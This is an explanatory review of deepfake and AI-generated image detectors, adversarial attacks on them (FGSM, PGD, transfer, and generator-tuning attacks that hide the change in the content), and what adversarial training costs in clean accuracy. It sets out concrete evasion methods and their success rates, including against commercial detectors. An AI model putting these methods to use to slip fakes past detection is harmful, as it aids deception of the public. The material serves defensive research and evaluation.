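# Can deepfake detectors be made robust without adversarial training, and what does adversarial training cost?

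## What are deepfake detectors, adversarial attacks and adversarial training?

A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels an image, video or recording as real or AI-generated. It gives each file a score, usually a probability, and the operator sets the threshold above which a file counts as fake. Face-swap detectors look for replaced faces or changed expressions in pictures of real people, while other detectors look for pictures that a generative model made from scratch. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a detector misclassify a file. Adversarial training, the standard defence, means training the detector on files altered by such attacks, with their correct labels.

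Developers build most detectors by collecting examples labeled real or fake and running a training program that adjusts the detector's weights (the numbers that turn an input into a score) until the scores match the labels. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence that goes into the classifier.

### The evidence detectors use

The most direct approach gives the classifier raw pixels. Many generators build an image by enlarging a small internal grid several times, a process called upsampling, which leaves faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* (Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors, several of which take raw pixels. CNN-F is an ordinary image-recognition network further trained on real and generated images. Patch-Forensics scores small patches separately and then combines the scores, and Gram-Net uses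 texture statistics.

Upsampling also leaves marks in an image's frequency spectrum, which measures how much of the image is coarse variation and how much is fine detail. Generated images often have sharp peaks in this spectrum that photographs lack. The detector that Abdullah and colleagues label DCT computes the spectrum with a discrete cosine transform and passes it to logistic regression, a very simple classifier. However, according to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a small change to a generator's upsampling layer is enough to remove the peaks.

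The spectrum alone is also weaker evidence than the pixels. Cunha, Sotomaior and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection*, trained the same networks on different inputs and compared them by AUC. AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A network called Xception reached an AUC of 0.884 from pixels and 0.686 from the strength of each frequency.

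A noise residual is what remains of an image after the detector subtracts a denoised version of it. The residual contains little of the depicted scene, so the classifier cannot rely on subject matter. LNP, a detector described in *MiraGe* (2025), is based on the observation that real photographs have similar noise patterns and generated images deviate from them.

Reconstruction methods run the image through a generative model and measure the error, or difference, between the output and the input. Such a model tends to reproduce generated images better than photographs, so a low error suggests a fake. Some of these detectors need no training (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026), while others, such as DIRE, train a classifier on the errors. In both cases, the result can depend heavily on which generative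 model is used.

The newest family of detectors uses features from a backbone, a large network already trained for another purpose. Examples are OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and Meta's DINOv3, which was trained on pictures alone. The developer keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a small linear classifier on its features. UnivCLIP, another of the eight detectors in the study by Abdullah and colleagues, works this way.

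Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained such classifiers on fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on ten. The average AUC was 0.988 with the largest DINOv3 backbone. To find out what the classifier detected, they used a diffusion model to regenerate real photographs without changing their content. The scores still moved towards "fake", which rules out visible errors as the main cue. They then swapped frequency bands between the original and regenerated images and traced most of the effect to low and middle frequencies.

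That helps to explain why these detectors cope fairly well with compression and resizing, which mostly destroy fine detail. When Cunha and colleagues degraded their test images, Xception fell from 0.884 to 0.609, while frozen DINOv3 fell only from 0.809 to 0.726. An adversarial attack is a much harder test than compression because the attacker chooses the change that hurts the particular detector.

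### Why tiny changes suffice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person sees nothing unusual. To put a number on how small the alteration must be, researchers set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one colour value. A common choice is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

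A linear detector, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is the easiest place to see how small changes to an image can affect the output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and that colour values run from 0 to 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the total score s into a probability, so a score of 2.94 means a 95% probability that the image is fake.

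An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. (This ignores the few pixels already at full black or white.) Each change lowers the score by 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.00003, but together the 150,528 changes lower it by 4.72, from 2.94 to −1.78. The detector's probability that the image is fake falls from 95% to about 14.5%. Changes of 5/255 would have been enough to bring it down to even odds.

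Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because the damage comes from coordinating the changes and hardly at all from their size. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.012, so the verdict stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%.

This account goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, so the attacker's power grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets bigger. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. This second claim is less certain, because experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that deep networks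 bend more along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The sum above is therefore exact for a linear detector but only a guide to intuition for a deep one.

### How gradient attacks work

In a deep network, the attacker has to compute which direction to change the input in, because it cannot be read off a list of weights. The computation starts with the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the correct label y on input x. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

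The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change would make the error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On the linear detector above, this gives exactly the attack just described. On a deep network the gradient is accurate only close to the starting image, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the permitted range, the projection Π brings the image back inside:

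xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and PGD became the usual benchmark. The conjecture remains unproven, and the experiments behind it used small images of digits and everyday objects.

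Some attacks are not limited by a pixel budget. Abdullah and colleagues modified the image generator itself to produce fakes that detectors classify as real, hiding the change in the content, such as a smile or lipstick, rather than in added noise. Epsilon doesn't measure changes in content, so a defence that holds within 8/255 is not guaranteed to stop these attacks.

### What the attacker knows

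Both formulas need the model's gradients, so they describe a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and any defence in place, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights but can, for example, send altered images to the detector and learn from its answers. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

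In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or borrows a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the result to the real target. This works because different models often err on the same altered inputs. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) measured how much the success rate drops in transfer, using five face-swap detectors and a perturbation budget of 9/255. PGD images made using a detector's own weights succeeded against it 99.6% of the time. Images made on one detector still succeeded 89.8% of the time against a detector with a different architecture trained on the same data, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection in this test.

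### How researchers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a specific attack within a set budget, and it means little unless both are given. One network trained by Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD at the same budget. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

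Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector gets wrong, which equals 100% minus robust accuracy on the same inputs. It includes images the detector would have misjudged without the attack, so a paper that counts only images the detector classified correctly beforehand will report a different figure for the same attack.

Studies of fully synthetic images often use recall degradation instead. Recall is the share of fakes that a detector catches. Recall degradation is (R1 − R2)/R1, where R1 is recall before the attack and R2 is recall under it. If a detector catches 90 fakes in 100 and an attack cuts that to 45, recall falls by 45 percentage points, and the degradation is (0.90 − 0.45)/0.90, or 50%.

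Abdullah and colleagues report a real case that is more lopsided. Their DCT detector caught 99.6% of fakes before the attack, which cut its recall by 88.35%, to about 11.6%. UnivCLIP started lower, at 92.2%, but the same attack cut its recall by 12.47%, to 80.7%.

Recall degradation does not count false alarms. A detector that labels every image fake is useless, but it catches every fake both before and after the attack, so its recall degradation is zero. A low recall degradation therefore needs to be reported with results on real images.

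### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues proposed looking instead for weights that make the loss small after the attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the current model, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. The updated model has new weak points, so the program computes new attacks for each batch, even for images it has attacked before.

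If the inner step always found the worst permitted change, a small final loss on an image would guarantee that no permitted change could make the model misclassify it. PGD finds only a good approximation, so the trained model withstands the attacks people have tried but has no such guarantee.

For a linear detector trained by logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the inner maximum exactly. The attacker lowers the score of every fake by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same 4.72 in the example above. A fake is therefore still detected after the attack only if its score starts above 4.72. Multiplying all the weights by some factor does not help, because the attacker's reduction changes by the same factor. Adversarial training thus requires the detector to put its weight on inputs where real and fake images differ by an amount that is large compared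 with 8/255. That may not be hard when telling cats from dogs, but the traces that give away a generated image are often far fainter, which is a reason to expect adversarial training to be harder on deepfake detectors than on most classifiers.

Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences. NIST lists it among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, along with randomized smoothing and formal verification, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still count it as a leading defence. It takes extra computing time and usually lowers clean accuracy. Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step greatly reduces the computation needed for training, but Teymourian and colleagues describe how models trained this way can abruptly lose nearly all their robustness to PGD while their accuracy against FGSM keeps rising.

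### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

In the strict form of adversarial training, developers "continually update" their supply of adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, so that the examples resist the current version of the model. Much of the deepfake literature uses the same name for a weaker method, in which developers attack a set of images once and add the results to the training data without updating them later.

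Serrano and colleagues, for instance, trained their detectors on a mix of 80% clean images and 20% attacked images made in advance. Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a fixed collection of fakes from their own modified generator. Training on a fixed set teaches the detector to handle the weak points of the model the attack was run on, but it doesn't include a search for the retrained detector's own weak points.

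According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), training on adversarial examples from separate models improves resistance to black-box attacks, which also come from separate models. Mądry and colleagues point out that this training does not work against a white-box attacker, because PGD reliably finds new adversarial examples for the trained network.

The choice of test can hide this. Serrano and colleagues tested their retrained detectors on images that had been attacked using the original, undefended detectors. Even their "white box" case therefore measures resistance to an attack on the old weights, and an attacker with the new weights might succeed much more often.

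Augmentation, unlike adversarial training, alters training inputs without reference to the model's errors, for example by compressing, blurring or cropping them, or by adding random noise. It is meant to prepare the detector for the changes that ordinary handling makes to a file. CNN-F was trained with augmentation to help it generalise to unfamiliar generators. The coin-toss calculation above gives reason to doubt that augmentation also protects against an attacker, at least for random noise.

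Goodfellow and colleagues ran that comparison on handwritten digits, using FGSM attacks that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range. The undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, and adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

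## How badly do undefended detectors fail under attack?

An attacker who has the weights of an undefended detector can usually make it fail almost completely. Attacks made without the weights remove anywhere from a few per cent of the detector's recall to most of it, depending on the detector and the attacker's surrogate model.

### Early attacks with added noise

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) attacked CNN-F, which was among the best detectors available at the time. Its developers had trained it on fakes from one generator, ProGAN, but it also detected images from ten others and handled compression and blurring. Its AUC on the test images was 0.966 before any attack.

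The main white-box attack changed each colour value by at most one step in 255, an eighth of the common 8/255 budget. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.0005, so an attacked fake scored higher than a real photograph in only about one of every 2,000 comparisons. Changing only 1% of the pixels got half of the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% past it. A second detector, which looks for traces in the frequency spectrum, fell from 99% recall on ProGAN images to zero when half of the pixels changed by a single step.

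For the black-box test, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller surrogate network that reached an AUC of only 0.85. Images altered to fool this surrogate, again with changes of one step, cut CNN-F's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. The attack therefore worked even with a mediocre surrogate, although both networks were trained on ProGAN images, which probably helped it transfer.

CNN-F could also be fooled by changes about a tenth as large as those needed to fool a network that classifies photographs by subject, which fits the earlier point that generators leave faint traces. Some of this fragility may have come from JPEG compression. The average attack pattern lined up with the 8-by-8 pixel grid that JPEG uses, and Carlini and Farid suspected but did not confirm that CNN-F had learned a compression artefact from its training data.

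They concluded that developers have to plan for deliberate attacks as well as compression, resizing and blur. They doubted that adversarial training alone would be enough, because it gives only limited robustness in ordinary image classification and they considered detection harder. They also warned that a detector people trust too much may be worse than none, because a fake that passes it gains credibility. Still, they thought even a beatable detector was worth having, because it makes a convincing fake harder to produce.

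### Attacks that change the content

One of the 2020 attacks searched for a setting of StyleGAN, a face generator, that made CNN-F classify the resulting faces as real, without adding anything to the finished images. It cut CNN-F's AUC on StyleGAN faces from 0.99 to 0.17. The search needed CNN-F's gradients, but Abdullah and colleagues later developed a version for an attacker who has neither the detector's weights nor query access.

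The attacker starts with a fake face and a text prompt such as "a smiling face". A program called StyleCLIP edits the face to match the prompt, using a generator called StyleGAN2. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on the generator's output and on public photographs. The attacker then keeps the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator's weights to make the surrogate classify the edited face as real without reducing the face's visual quality.

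The attack alters the fine statistics of the pixels as well as the content, so the smile alone does not explain why the detector is fooled. Abdullah and colleagues compared attacked faces with faces that the unadjusted generator had edited using the same prompts, and found only slight visible differences, such as a lighter skin tone or green eyes. More importantly, the ordinary fakes had, on average, clear artefacts in their frequency spectrum and the attacked fakes did not, even though none of the surrogates was built on frequency features.

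Abdullah and colleagues retrained all eight detectors on unattacked StyleGAN2 faces. This favored the detectors and ruled out an unfamiliar generator as the cause of any failure. The researchers then attacked 1,000 fake faces with each of three surrogate models, built on the pretrained backbones EfficientNet, ViT and CLIP-ResNet, from smallest to largest. The table gives the recall degradation for each surrogate. The last column shows the recall left after the CLIP-ResNet attack, calculated by applying that degradation to the starting recall.

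| Detector | Evidence it uses | Recall before | Degradation, EfficientNet | Degradation, ViT | Degradation, CLIP-ResNet | Recall left, CLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency spectrum | 99.6% | 57.43% | 53.41% | 88.35% | 11.6% |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP features of the image and of an automatic caption | 78.8% | 75.76% | 78.43% | 80.04% | 15.7% |
| MesoNet | Mid-scale image features | 99.5% | 44.82% | 34.67% | 76.08% | 23.8% |
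| Resynthesis | Errors left after rebuilding the image | 98.7% | 44.58% | 37.39% | 73.96% | 25.7% |
| CNN-F | Pixels | 97.1% | 40.06% | 32.23% | 70.85% | 28.3% |
| Gram-Net | Texture statistics | 99.6% | 41.67% | 36.04% | 47.20% | 52.6% |
| Patch-Forensics | Small patches | 91.3% | 28.37% | 13.47% | 40.96% | 53.9% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP features of the image | 92.2% | 4.56% | 4.66% | 12.47% | 80.7% |

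The largest surrogate did the most damage to every detector. UnivCLIP held up far better than the rest, but CLIP features alone don't explain this, because DE-FAKE uses them too and lost most of its recall. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that DE-FAKE's captions are the weak point. DCT did worst here but best in a separate test on images from 16 user-made variants of Stable Diffusion, so coping with new generators is evidently a different ability from resisting an attacker.

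The starting recall was measured on unedited faces, so the degradation includes any effect of the editing itself. But the editing was the same kind for all three surrogates, so it can hardly explain why DCT lost 53% of its recall with one surrogate and 88% with another.

A second group reran part of the experiment in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) and came within 3% of the original figures for DCT, CNN-F and Resynthesis. They could not reproduce the figures for two other detectors. DE-FAKE lost 27% to 40% of its recall, about half the original loss or less, while Patch-Forensics lost 34% to 73%, far more than before. The discrepancy was unresolved when they submitted their paper, so these two detectors' places in the table are uncertain.

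The attack is cheap, at about $10 for 840 images. Each image took 39 seconds on average on a graphics processor that rents for $1.10 an hour. The figures above are for detectors that had not been trained on attacked images. Three of them did much better after Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned them on such images, and a new detector whose backbone was trained on a larger dataset also did much better.

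### Seven newer detectors

Shahjahan and colleagues also ran seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on data that Abdullah and colleagues had released. The best, D3, was 81.9% accurate. SPAI reached 66.0%, CO-SPY 61.8% and Upsampling 54.8%, while FIRE and ManifoldBias scored exactly 50% and Directionality 48.7%. Guessing gives 50% on a set with equal numbers of real and fake images. Shahjahan and colleagues compare these results with much higher accuracy on other datasets, such as 100% for FIRE and 95.2% for Upsampling, and attribute the difference to the attack.

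The evidence for that is weak. These seven detectors used their published weights, so unlike the eight older detectors, they had no training on the StyleCLIP data. A detector can do badly on an unfamiliar generator even without an attack, and a comparison between two different datasets cannot separate that failure from the effect of an attack.

The test set may not even have contained attacked images. Shahjahan and colleagues call it the Surrogate StyleCLIP dataset, a name Abdullah and colleagues use for the photographs and ordinary StyleGAN2 faces on which they trained their surrogates. If the two sets are the same, the seven accuracies measure only how well the detectors classify unfamiliar images.

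The more detailed results for D3 also suggest that most of its errors come from poor generalisation. Its accuracy was 80.8% on unattacked StyleCLIP images, and 78.8%, 81.3% and 85.9% on images attacked through the CLIP-ResNet, ViT and EfficientNet surrogates. These attacks lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points, and it did better on two of the attacked sets than on the unattacked one. Its accuracy fell further, to 75.2%, only on a set made with a surrogate that had itself been trained on attacked images. Shahjahan and colleagues give no such breakdown for the other six detectors.

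A badly placed threshold may also explain part of the loss. ManifoldBias had 50% accuracy but an average precision of 0.706. Average precision measures how well the scores rank fakes above real images across all thresholds, and guessing would give about 0.5 on a balanced set. The scores therefore still partly separated fakes from real images, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 did not capture that separation.

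### Noise that transfers between detectors

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) met the same generalisation problem when building *RAID*, a public set of attacked images for testing new detectors, and dealt with it before they attacked anything. They needed seven detectors that worked well on their unattacked images, but CNN-F with its published weights had an AUC of 0.46 on those images, slightly worse than guessing. Retraining raised it to 0.99. They retrained four of the seven detectors, including CNN-F, but one of the four still reached only 63% accuracy.

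The set starts from 24,000 images, of which 4,800 are real and 19,200 are fakes from four text-to-image generators. For each image, a PGD attack searched for a change that raised the average loss of all seven detectors. Running the attack at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 gave 72,000 attacked images. A later revision added two sets of the same size, made with other attack algorithms, for a total of 216,000. The attack also pushes detectors towards labelling real images as fake, so a detector's AUC can fall far below 0.5.

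White-box attacks on the individual detectors at 16/255 reduced the AUC of five detectors to 0.00 and of the other two to 0.03 and 0.05. Attacks made against a single surrogate transferred much less consistently. Images made against detectors with a CLIP backbone fooled other CLIP-based detectors, but CNN-F and a closely related detector kept an AUC of at least 0.93. Images made against those two networks had little effect on two of the three CLIP-based detectors.

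Attacking several detectors together removed most of this protection. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six of the seven detectors at once and tested the resulting images on the seventh. Its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, whichever detector was left out. An attacker with varied surrogates therefore doesn't need to know what kind of network the target uses.

A control test rules out the explanation that any noise of this size would do. Random noise within the same budgets lowered the AUC of the left-out detectors by 10% to 16% of its starting value on average, against 65% to 87% for the attack. (Eddoubi and colleagues call this relative fall the "attack success rate", but it is not the share of images that a detector gets wrong.)

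It is harder to fool detectors that were not used to make the images. The table gives the AUC of five such detectors, which other groups developed and trained.

| Detector | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| D3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

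All five scored lower, but OmniAID and DDA collapsed while the other three declined more gradually. Eddoubi and colleagues also built four detectors on other backbones, whose scores fell from between 0.82 and 0.89 to between 0.65 and 0.74 at 16/255. Attacks are thus far from certain to transfer to an unfamiliar detector, and the results within the group of seven make transfer look easier than it is. This noise hurt D3 considerably, while the content-changing attack hardly affected it.

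Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial services on 50 fakes, before and after the attack. Sightengine's accuracy fell from 66% to zero and HIVE's from 60% to 44%. Fifty images are too few for precise estimates, but chance can't explain a drop as large as Sightengine's.

They describe RAID as a one-way test: failing it shows that a detector is not robust, but passing it does not show the opposite.

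### Does visible noise make an attack harmless?

An attacker can add noise to any finished picture, including one that has to show a particular event or person. The attack by Abdullah and colleagues changes the picture's content instead, and it requires a generator whose weights the attacker can adjust. It doesn't try to preserve the identity of the face, so it is suitable for making a plausible profile picture but not for faking a photograph of a specific politician. The published test covers only faces from StyleCLIP.

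Noise is easier to damage in transit. After ordinary JPEG compression, the 16/255 attack on left-out detectors lowered the AUC of the CLIP-based ones by 45% to 67%, compared with 87% to 98% before compression. It remained about as effective against most of the others. Eddoubi and colleagues did not design their noise to survive compression, and they expect that an attacker focusing on one target could make it more durable.

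Shahjahan and colleagues treat noise attacks as the lesser threat because they degrade the image. They left RAID out of their main evaluation because of its Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much two sets of images differ and is near zero for very similar sets. They calculated a KID of 0.026 for RAID and compared it with 0.008 from Abdullah and colleagues.

That comparison is invalid because the 0.008 is for unattacked Stable Diffusion images. For the attacked faces, Abdullah and colleagues report distances of 0.005 to 0.017, with the highest for the most effective surrogate. They measured these distances from unattacked fakes, not real photographs. We can't determine from these numbers whether noise or changed content harms a picture's realism more.

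There is better evidence that RAID's larger budgets leave visible marks. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.85 between attacked and original images at 8/255 but only 0.47 at 32/255, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the noise imperceptible. Yet 8/255 was enough to lower DDA from 0.93 to 0.52. The black-box attack of 2020 used a budget of 1/255, which nobody would notice, although its surrogate and target had learned from the same generator. Attackers therefore have to damage images visibly to fool unfamiliar detectors, and the amount of damage depends on how good their surrogates are. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2026) also found that adversarial examples work against leading detectors under real-world conditions.

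Carlini and Farid questioned whether attackers need to be so discreet. Resizing, cropping or recompressing a fake often lowered recall by more than ten percentage points without any adversarial attack. Someone who wants a fake profile picture can also upload different faces until the detector misses one, which takes ten attempts on average if it catches 90% of fakes.

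## How much accuracy on ordinary inputs does adversarial training cost?

On the standard image-classification benchmarks, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of roughly 4 to 14 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same network. The loss depends on the task and the attack budget, and no known method removes it at the usual budget of 8/255. These figures come from object classifiers, where researchers have measured the loss most thoroughly, and they don't establish how much accuracy deepfake detectors lose.

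### The gap across 186 published models

Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean and robust accuracy of the new model but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The models date from 2018 to 2024 and were built for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One of the two CIFAR-10 tracks limits the Euclidean length of the attack's whole change to an image to 0.5, instead of capping the change to each colour value.

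The table gives average accuracies in per cent and average gaps in percentage points. Where Bunzel found no published accuracy for a model's exact architecture, the comparison uses that of a related one. The "exact matches" column excludes these cases.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap, exact matches | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to best ordinary model |
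|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

The accuracy gap on ImageNet grows from 8.5 to 17.9 points when the robust model is compared with the best ordinary model instead of an ordinary one with the same architecture. The best ordinary model, CoCa, reaches 91.0%, partly because of its different design and its pretraining on billions of images. The larger gap is the accuracy an organisation gives up by choosing a robust model over the best one available. The same-architecture comparison is a better measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

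The 17.5-point drop for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because the comparison seems to include a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its related ordinary network. That implies the ordinary network reaches 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the related network on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point drop from exact matches is safer, although it is based on only ten models.

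Other choices probably make the gap look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinarily trained models from the original training recipes in a popular software library, although the library also offers improved recipes. The paper's tables are more reliable than its figure captions, one of which wrongly puts every CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy.

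Only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, and the first comparison used a related architecture. The best recent models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the averages suggest. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to just under 14.

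### The price of a larger budget

A leaderboard mixes models from many groups with different training recipes. Hou and Liu (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the budget of the attacks used in training. They then attacked each version with 20-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 1/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
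|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 43.1% |

Training against the smallest attacks (1/255) lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by two points, and training against the largest (8/255) lowers it by eleven. Training against 8/255 attacks also gives less protection against 1/255 attacks than training against 1/255 attacks does.

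The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depends as much on the task as on the perturbation budget. With the same network and a training budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-100 but 9 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many classes, so the number of classes alone doesn't explain the loss.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a much larger loss for networks trained to tell 200 bird species apart. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 73.7% with ordinary training to 34.6% with PGD training at 8/255. One possible reason is that bird species differ in small details, as real and generated images do. But the dataset has only about 6,000 training images, and other forms of adversarial training kept clean accuracy between 47% and 57%, so these small differences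 may explain only part of the loss.

Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been attacked. Participants recognised more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 but nearly always missed those altered at 1/255. Unlike ordinary viewers, they knew that some images had been altered. Still, a defender who mainly fears attacks that nobody notices might reasonably train against smaller alterations and lose less accuracy on ordinary inputs.

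Whether adversarial training is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen, because the loss of clean accuracy affects every ordinary file. Suppose all attackers know the weights and use the full 8/255. On Hou and Liu's figures, the network trained for 8/255 makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if attackers have altered more than about 20% of the inputs. For attacks at 1/255 and a network trained for them, the threshold is about 6.5%. An operator might choose adversarial training at much lower attack rates if missing an attacked fake does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

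### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

For some kinds of data, no training method can avoid the loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this with a simple model of a classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to work it out from two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
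- Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number.

With 100 weak features and η = 0.3, the sign of any single weak feature matches the label only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it lands more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature.

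An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.6 can shift all the weak features against the label. This changes the mean of their average from 0.3y to −0.3y, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under the attack.

Combining the features differently doesn't avoid the conflict. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, while the strong feature usually still matches the right label. The features disagree in the same way in the 5% of clean cases where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier should rely on the weak features in those cases, but it can't distinguish them from attacked inputs.

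The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors in at most 1% of cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of that 5%. Under attack it follows the strong feature equally rarely, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this example, so at 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

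More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the data distribution. The result proves that such tasks exist, but it does not by itself show whether photographs are like this. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits, using linear classifiers. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain threshold. When the researchers let an ordinary classifier use more of the weak pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

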